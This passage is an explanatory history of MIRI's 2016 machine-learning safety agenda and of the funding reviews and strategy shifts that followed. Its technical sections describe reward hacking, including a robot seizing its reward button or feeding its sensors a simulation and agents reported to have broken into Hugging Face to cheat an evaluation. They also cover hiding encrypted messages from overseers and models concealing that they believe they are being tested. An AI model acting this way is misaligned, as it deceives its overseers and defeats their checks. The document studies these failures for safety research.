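But if none of the ten hypotheses is correct, the remaining hypotheses may all give the same wrong answer, and the learner won't ask. A real system's hypotheses will rarely include an exact description of the world. Taylor and colleagues also note that efficient methods existed only for simple cases, such as small finite sets of hypotheses. One variant tolerates some errors in the whole set, but even with linear rules, the number of labels it needs may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Taylor was trying a weaker assumption, that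 the learner's prior gives every possible rule at least 1/k of the probability an ideal prior would. Early results were promising for some classification tasks.

Research on safe exploration applies a similar idea to systems that act. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), a learner keeps a set of plausible models of its environment and a cautious policy to fall back on. At each step, it considers the worst cost any model predicts if it acts now and then switches to the cautious policy. If the total cost could reach a set limit, it switches for good. This keeps the expected cost below the limit, but only if at least one model predicts costs at least as high as the real ones.

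### Robust human imitation

A system that consults a person about some decisions could go further and always try to do what that person would do if they had time to think. Taylor and colleagues argue that a system that succeeded would do no worse than the person would with the system's abilities. The goal still needs careful wording, because a system might perform brain surgery on the person to find out what they would have done.

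One way to train an imitator is to use a second network, the discriminator, to classify each answer as the imitator's or a person's. The imitator is rewarded when the discriminator misclassifies its answer as a person's, so it learns only those human qualities whose absence the discriminator can detect. If the discriminator can assess grammar but not content, the imitator will learn to write grammatical answers that may be wrong. An imitator that draws pictures could add things no human artist would, as long as they were too subtle for the discriminator to detect. Taylor left open whether the discriminator has to be smarter than the imitator, and by how much.

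Imitation may also be inefficient. To copy an engineer designing a new type of jet engine, a system may need a detailed model of the engineer's mind, which could be harder to learn than engineering.

Developers later trained language models to imitate human text on an enormous scale, without a discriminator. The models predict text one piece at a time, and the penalty is larger the less probability they gave to the piece that actually came next. This penalty covers content as well as grammar, but it is an average. Suppose a model copies a person perfectly except that it gives a disastrous answer one time in a million. Its average penalty rises by only about a millionth of a nat, the usual unit, per answer, so the flaw would barely affect training. No result from 2025 or 2026 appears to provide the guarantee against rare failures that MIRI wanted.

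### Informed oversight

A person can train a system by letting it try a task and rewarding good results, instead of showing it how to do the work. Suppose a system writes novels and a person scores them. The system could copy an existing novel and reword it enough to defeat a text search. Anyone who compared the two books would see the copying, but they would first have to find the original, so the system can cheat even if its overseer is much more intelligent. Taylor and colleagues also describe a system that draws cats and hides encrypted messages in the finest details of the image. Without the key, the messages look exactly like the random noise in an ordinary picture, so a more intelligent overseer is no better at spotting them.

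Paul Christiano, a researcher at OpenAI, suggested training the system to produce both an action and a report that helps the overseer judge it. If the action is writing a novel, the report could list the books the novel drew on. The training would have to reward an informative report even when the report lowers the novel's score, because otherwise the system would gain by leaving out a book it copied. It was unclear what such reports should contain in general. A list of books can expose plagiarism but not hidden messages, and designers can't ask for information about kinds of cheating they haven't thought of. The overseer must also be able to tell whether the report is complete, which brings back part of the original problem.

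The written reasoning of current models is a kind of report that developers check for misbehaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that these checks may become less effective as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

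Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe its internal state in words and a second copy to reconstruct that state from the description. They used the descriptions in a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 to find cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. This gives the overseer information that the model left out of its own account. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

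### Generalizable environmental goals

An overseer's score reaches the system as a signal, which a capable enough system could produce itself. In Taylor's example, a robot earns a reward when a person presses a button after seeing it make a sandwich. A very capable robot would get more reward by taking the button and pressing it itself. Adding sensors makes this harder, but Taylor and colleagues doubt that it will stop a system that keeps getting better at fooling its sensors. They want the system to value having a sandwich in the room, so that it would give a low score to any plan for fooling all its sensors at once.

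They start from a state of the world G in which there is certainly a sandwich, because the system watched a person put it there. The system learns a function φ that summarises any state S as a short list of numbers, and then scores states by their distance from G:

U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖.

Everything now depends on φ. Consider three states:

- In state A, the robot has put a real sandwich in the room.
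- In state B, it has put a photograph of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale, and has tricked the person into pressing the button.
- In state C, it has unplugged its sensors and connected them to a simulation of a room with a sandwich.

A and B look the same at first but would look different if the robot moved the camera. If φ has to keep whatever helps predict future observations, it will probably distinguish them. This requirement doesn't help with C, because the simulation can supply exactly the observations that would follow from A, whatever the robot does next. φ may then give A and C the same summary, in which case the simulated sandwich would score as well as the real one.

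The proposed fix is to require that φ change slowly. Just before C, the robot can still turn away from the simulation and see that there is no sandwich, so φ should place this earlier state far from A. Suppose the distance is 10, and the designers limit changes in φ to at most 1 per step. C is one step later, so its distance from A is at least 9. If A matches G exactly, A scores 0 and C scores −9 or less. Slowly changing features had already proved useful in reinforcement learning, which is one reason Taylor and colleagues thought the idea worth exploring.

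They had not worked it out formally, and it has an obvious weakness. The limit applies to each step, so a robot that moved into the simulation over ten or more steps could still end up with the same summary as A. Real sandwiches can also appear suddenly, such as when someone puts one on the table, and a slowly changing φ would be late to recognise them.

Later researchers mostly call this problem *reward hacking*, which means earning a reward without doing the intended task. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) discusses a case from July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to learn how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, found a signal inside models that accompanies reward hacking and built detectors for it. Detection lets developers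 catch the behaviour but doesn't change the model's goal. A model that reward hacks also hasn't necessarily become hostile in general. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, training produced a model that used a wide range of such tricks but showed few signs of dangerous behaviour elsewhere.

### Conservative concepts

Even a system whose goal is to make a real object may make a useless one. Suppose it learns from 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and then has to make a screwdriver. If it learns the simplest rule that separates the two groups, the rule may allow a screwdriver too tiny to use, which takes fewer resources to make. If it learns the narrowest rule, only the original 10,000 count as screwdrivers, and it can't make a new one because it can't copy any of them exactly. The designers want a concept between these extremes, so that the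 system makes a fairly ordinary screwdriver.

MIRI uses the example of a cooking robot to distinguish conservative concepts from ambiguity identification. The robot finds the fridge nearly empty and considers whether to cook the cat. A robot that identifies ambiguity would ask whether cats are food, while one with conservative concepts would assume they are not, because rejecting some good food is safer than cooking the cat.

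Choosing the object that a classifier is most confident about does not work, because its confidence can be wildly wrong on unusual inputs. In one experiment, a classifier identified a picture of a panda with 57% confidence, but after researchers made a tiny change to the picture, it classified it as a gibbon with 99% confidence. Labelling more strange examples helps, but there are always others. A discriminator of the kind used for imitation has the opposite fault and may reject every new screwdriver because the paint is slightly the wrong shade.

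Taylor and colleagues suggested counting only unambiguous examples as members of the concept, or generating new objects that match the old ones in their important features. They were unsure whether there was a single natural idea of conservatism.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) deals with the same difficulty in scoring a language model's answers. Its system writes up to 512 answers and picks the best by combining a reward model's score with a penalty for unfamiliar answers. Using both did better than using either alone for most of the answer counts tested. Similarly, a useful concept of a screwdriver must be neither too broad nor too narrow.

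*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) is about which examples experts should label, since an automatic judge can be right about typical answers but still overrate a few rare ones. In tests on clinical notes and on flattery of users, correcting the judge with samples of the model's own output did not stop reward hacking, but correcting it with examples chosen by a method called envelope sampling reduced the hacking.

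### Mild optimization

A system with a perfect concept of a paperclip might still make as many as it could. If it had to make a fixed number, it would still have no reason to stop checking its work, like the robot with the cauldron. Bostrom suggested that a system should *satisfice*, or accept any plan that is good enough. Suppose it must make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9% chance of success. The first plan it thinks of might be to make as many as physically possible, and this plan would be acceptable because satisficing sets no upper limit on effort.

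Taylor's alternative, which MIRI published in 2015, is the *quantilizer*. It starts from a trusted probability distribution D over actions, such as how likely a human is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q (the top 1% if q = 0.01), in proportion to their probabilities under D.

Restricting the choice to the top fraction q makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before. Let c(a) ≥ 0 be a cost of action a that the designers forgot to include in the utility function. If Q is the quantilizer's distribution, then

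E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a) = E_D[c]/q.

For example, suppose one in every 1,000 actions under D causes a disaster with a cost of 1, so the expected cost is 0.001. In the worst case, all the disastrous actions rank in the top 1%, where they make up a tenth of the total. The quantilizer's expected cost is then 0.1, which is 100 times as high. A maximiser might choose a disastrous action every time. Taylor proved that when the hidden cost is the worst possible for a given average under D, no other strategy offers a better trade-off between expected utility and expected cost.

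It is hard to find a suitable D. A random action from D must be very safe, yet one from the top 1% must be likely to do the job. If only one human plan in a billion would cure cancer, q would have to be about one in a billion, and the bound would allow the hidden cost to grow a billionfold. Repeated choices make this worse, because a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% twice can make a particular pair of actions 10,000 times as likely as it is under D. Choosing a complete plan once avoids this multiplication but requires a trusted distribution of complete plans.

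The bound also assumes that the benefits the designers left out are limited. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed that it fails if these benefits can be arbitrarily large. Huge benefits could then cancel huge harms in the average over D, and the quantilizer might keep the harmful actions while discarding the beneficial ones. Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple games with misleading rewards, and they beat the maximisers in all three. They did better than plain imitation of human players in one game and somewhat worse in the other two, including pinball, the only game in which the bound applied. Carey noted that the programs only approximated true quantilizers, so the theory did not fully cover them.

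People often have a language model write N answers and use a scoring program to pick the best. This makes any particular answer at most N times as likely as if the model wrote only one, so picking the best of 100 has the same hundredfold limit as quantilizing at 1%. The limit is useful only if the model's ordinary answers are already very safe.

Stronger selection can also make the result worse before it reaches any such limit. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes conditions under which the true quality of the answers rises and then falls, and proposes balancing the score against staying close to the original model. In a small numerical example in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), the true reward rose from 0.31 to 0.67 as optimisation increased, then dropped to 0.40. With a different flawed score, optimisation did harm from the start,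 because it favoured a bad answer that the original model could already easily produce. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a related problem in models that control robots. The more candidate actions the system could choose from, the more it favoured those whose predicted scores were too high.

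## MIRI's strategy for 2016 and what came of it

In its August 2016 strategy, MIRI put technical progress first, then a larger team, then closer ties with other researchers. Taylor's machine learning agenda would take about half the research effort. LaVictoire, Critch, Stuart Armstrong and Ryan Carey, who later tested quantilizers, would also work on it, while Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski and others continued with agent foundations. The scale was small, and MIRI (2017) put its 2016 spending at $1.73 million. A $300,000 gift from the computational biologist Blake Borgeson was its second-largest donation up to then.

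The second agenda rested partly on the assumption that AGI might come within a couple of decades. In a question session MIRI (2016) held in October, Rob Bensinger, who ran MIRI's research communications, said that investment in AI made an early arrival more likely. Researchers at OpenAI and Google were also becoming interested in long-term safety, which made it more useful to work on problems they would recognise.

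One questioner pointed out that MIRI claimed to do work others would neglect, but machine learning was not a neglected field. Taylor replied that the particular problems MIRI had chosen were neglected. Others might reach them eventually, Taylor said, but if AGI came soon there would be less safety research in total. Good early papers would also give later researchers something to build on.

### Three places to start

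*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) appeared in June 2016, a month before MIRI published its new machine learning agenda. Written by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, it listed five practical problems about accidents in machine learning systems. MIRI compared the paper with its own two agendas by where each started. The agent foundations agenda started with the long-term problems that people understood least, because those seemed likely to need the most work and to change the overall picture. *Concrete Problems* started with the long-term problems most applicable to existing systems, because those were easiest to connect to existing research. MIRI placed the machine learning agenda between the two.

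MIRI also matched up the topics, sometimes very roughly:

| Agent foundations | Machine learning agenda | *Concrete Problems* |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | Generalizable environmental goals | Avoiding reward hacking |
| Ambiguity identification | Inductive ambiguity identification | Robustness to distributional change |
| Domesticity | Impact measures | Avoiding negative side effects |
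| – | Informed oversight | Scalable oversight |
| – | – | Safe exploration |

The starting point affects how researchers find out whether they are right. Those working on reward hacking in an existing system can try a fix and see whether the hacking stops, while those working on logical uncertainty can prove theorems. Both kinds of check were harder for the middle agenda, because the systems it concerned did not exist and most of its problems had no exact mathematical statement.

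According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), the publication of *Concrete Problems* also led the institute to spend less time on outreach to the wider AI community and more time collaborating with people it already knew at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind.

### Open Philanthropy's review

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. The foundation asked for five of MIRI's best results from the previous 18 months and favoured work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what another hire might contribute. All five results came from agent foundations. Four were about logical uncertainty, and the fifth, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about programs that reason about programs like themselves.

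Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four papers in detail. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student also wrote reviews. Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and how it might make advanced AI safer. The staff and advisers then met for a day to discuss what they had found.

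Most reviewers considered the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, which its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy summed up the advisers' view by comparing the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. The advisers generally did not think solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for reducing risk. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

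Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that agent foundations had little potential compared with other research it could fund, though it called the second conclusion particularly tentative. It still gave MIRI $500,000 for the year, because it thought its assessment might be wrong and wanted more people and more varied approaches in a very small field. It also credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001. However, it worried that MIRI's undiplomatic style had put mainstream researchers off the subject, and that Taylor was the only staff member with much hands-on machine learning experience.

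The review did not examine the machine learning agenda thoroughly, because hardly any work on it existed yet. Logical induction had no outside review. Only Dewey and Christiano assessed it, because MIRI had not written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. MIRI (2016) mentioned when it announced the grant that the four advisers had also co-written *Concrete Problems*. This overlap matters more for the review's conclusion that MIRI's problems were not very relevant than for its conclusion about MIRI's progress, which the outside academics helped to judge. The conclusion about relevance came mainly from Open Philanthropy's staff and the advisers, who had just proposed starting with other problems. However, few other people were qualified to advise, and the advisers' views differed. Christiano, who had thought about these topics longest and had worked with MIRI, was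 the most optimistic about its research.

### MIRI's reply and the argument that followed

Before the reviews, Soares sent Open Philanthropy his predictions, which appear in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares 2016). For "Inductive Coherence", one of the papers on logical uncertainty, he gave a 60% chance that outside reviewers would find it "meh", with 20% each for good and bad. He correctly expected a lukewarm response overall, but he gave Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, which was received better than the others, only a 10% chance of a good outside review. He also said he would be surprised if anyone found a result incorrect. One reviewer did find gaps in a proof, and Taylor published clarifications.

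Yudkowsky had also sent comments in advance. He expected that any technique people could use in a real AI would have a simple core, which a reviewer might think obvious. He thought that if MIRI's answer to a problem looked hard, its researchers were still confused about the subject. On this view, technical difficulty is a poor measure of progress, and one would expect reviewers to be unimpressed whether or not MIRI was succeeding. The reviews would then count little against MIRI, but they would also give a funder no reason to believe in it.

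Soares agreed that neither of the two completed papers on logical uncertainty was compelling by itself. One showed how to assign probabilities consistent with logical relations, so that, for example, the probabilities of two mutually exclusive claims never add up to more than 1. The other showed how to learn patterns, such as how often each digit appears in π. The obvious methods for these two tasks did not work together, and attempts to combine them led to logical induction. MIRI therefore considered the earlier papers more important than the reviewers did.

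The disagreement was clearest in an exchange about reinforcement learning. Q-learning, a popular training method, systematically overestimates how good situations are. Researchers had recently found a correction and shown that it improved modern systems. One adviser gave this as an example of good research in the area. Soares agreed but expected the machine learning community to do such work without MIRI. He also agreed with the advisers that people probably would not have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reason. But he was more pessimistic than they were about aligning such systems without that understanding, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of system came first.

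Taylor set out the case for agent foundations more fully the following year, by distinguishing the reasoning that designers understand from the reasoning that arises inside a system. In the Go program AlphaGo, for instance, the designers understood the tree search and the training method but not whatever its neural network was doing to choose promising moves. The argument runs as follows:

1. The first AI systems powerful enough to change the world's course will be good at planning for consequences.
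2. Ordinary AI development will not produce a method for such planning that designers understand.
3. The planning will therefore arise inside parts of the system that nobody understands, and probably with a goal that nobody chose.

MIRI hoped to find a simple theory of good reasoning so that designers could design an AI's planning explicitly. Taylor admitted that nobody had made a clean argument for studying decision theory rather than pursuing other routes to such a theory, and that the choice rested mostly on intuition. Even if MIRI succeeded, designers would still have to give the planner the right goal.

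In 2017 Dewey gave this programme about a 10% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI, even if it became mature. He agreed that AIXI and similar theories were unsatisfying but knew of no case where a complete theory of that kind had helped anyone predict or fix a fault in a real AI system. He also took it as a bad sign that few AI researchers had become advocates. Dewey preferred to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He thought such a system need not imitate human judgement perfectly, because even a rough idea of what people want rules out killing them. Soares answered that some small early design choices are very hard to undo. For example, the designers of the C programming language chose in the 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and this was still causing security flaws decades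 later.

Today's language models learn from human writing and feedback, much as Dewey favoured, but their reasoning is opaque, as Taylor's second step predicted. Opaque reasoning doesn't necessarily come with a goal nobody chose. Dewey's approach aimed to prevent such a goal from arising, and the case for agent foundations depends most on the claim that one would.

Dewey still wanted MIRI to continue at roughly its existing size, since few others would do its work. In October 2017 Open Philanthropy went further and granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Its main reason was that a machine learning researcher it considered outstanding had reviewed logical induction very positively. It had also made more grants in the field by then, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. Its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical on balance, but it now thought there was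 a stronger case that the research had a small but real chance of being extremely valuable. In February 2019 it granted MIRI another $2.65 million over two years.

### Soares's scores for 2016

Soares also forecast MIRI's progress in each research area and scored the actual progress afterwards. On the scale in MIRI's 2017 strategy, 1 means limited progress, 3 modest and 5 sizable.

| Research area | Forecast for 2016 | Score for 2016 |
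|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 5 | 5 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 1 | 4 |
| Error tolerance | 3 | 1 |
| Value specification | 3 | 2 |

Each score reflects the largest result in an area, so ten modest results count the same as one. MIRI scored its own work, and it published the forecasts only in August, when it already knew about logical induction. The scores are therefore better evidence of where MIRI was disappointed than of how good its results were. A later MIRI review gives some of the forecasts differently under renamed headings, but the figures here match what Soares wrote that August.

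Vingean reflection advanced more than Soares expected. He had made it a low priority because he doubted that easy gains remained without progress in logical uncertainty or decision theory. Logical induction supplied some of that progress, and MIRI credits most of this advance in Vingean reflection to methods that use probabilities where earlier work used proofs.

The disappointments were in error tolerance and value specification, where MIRI classed most of the machine learning agenda. Error tolerance had also scored 1 against a forecast of 3 in 2015, before that agenda existed. Soares forecast a score of only 1 in each area for 2017.

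### Why the machine learning agenda stalled

Taylor later said progress was slow partly because the problems were very hard. The team had chosen them because they seemed important and might be solvable. Taylor also said the team had weaker intuitions to start from than researchers in agent foundations had. Before anyone found logical induction, for instance, a researcher could already feel fairly sure that some method would give sensible probabilities in the long run. For most of the eight problems, the team had only a flawed existing approach and a vague sense that people do better.

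It was also unclear what would count as success. Taylor doubted that the problem of environmental goals had a recognisable mathematical statement, and without one a theorist cannot know when the problem is solved. Taylor preferred theory to experiment, but theory alone did not solve these problems. The most concrete ideas were about inductive ambiguity identification, and Taylor came to think this work was probably a dead end.

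MIRI also gave the agenda much less attention than it had announced. Taylor officially led it, but work on logical induction displaced it around September 2016. Taylor then spent the end of the year trying to understand why Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed, and later turned to strategy and how groups form beliefs. Taylor thought this was mostly the right use of the time but admitted that it made the official story somewhat misleading. The poor scores are therefore weaker evidence about the eight problems than they would be if half the team had worked on them with full effort for a year.

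Taylor and LaVictoire left MIRI in 2017. The newsletter that announced their departure also announced four new full-time researchers, including Demski. In its review of 2017, MIRI wrote that it still considered the problems highly important but had found them "less obviously tractable" than its other research. The people working on them had moved to other projects on good terms.

### From research to policy

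By 2017 MIRI's senior staff had come to think that AGI might arrive sooner, partly because AlphaGo had beaten the best human players without any large conceptual advance. The prospect of earlier AGI was a reason to work on machine learning, but MIRI did not return to Taylor's agenda. It hired software engineers and began new lines of research that relied more on experiments. It kept most of this work private, partly to avoid helping others build AGI faster and partly so that its researchers would not have to weigh the risks of publishing each result. Money was no longer the main constraint. MIRI raised about $5.8 million in 2017, more than two and a half times as much as in 2016, and roughly 42% of it came in cryptocurrency.

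At the end of that year, MIRI described what it considered the most likely route to a good outcome. A careful and trustworthy project would get well ahead of its competitors and build an aligned AGI with only the abilities needed to end the period of danger, much as Taylor had hoped of task-directed AI. MIRI's role was to help developers choose designs they could understand. It knew of no project that met all its conditions.

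In December 2020 Soares wrote that the new research had largely failed, since neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan and explaining why it thought the situation was dire. It changed its strategy in 2023, after ChatGPT had made politicians and the public more willing to discuss the danger. The new strategy, published in January 2024, put policy and communication ahead of research. Its main aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI thought this was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely than any other plan it knew of.

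One MIRI staff member disagreed in the same document, arguing that research was the institute's greater strength in the medium and long term. The staff member also argued that technical work on safety standards would do more to persuade governments and AI companies than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

Yudkowsky and Soares had moved furthest from the plans of 2016. By 2024 both believed that people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence. They wanted to make people smarter first, perhaps by copying human minds into computers, and leave the problem to them. In September 2025 they published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international ban on building AI more intelligent than humanity. The book compares present alignment research to alchemy because researchers have many hopeful ideas but no mature theory to show which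 would work.
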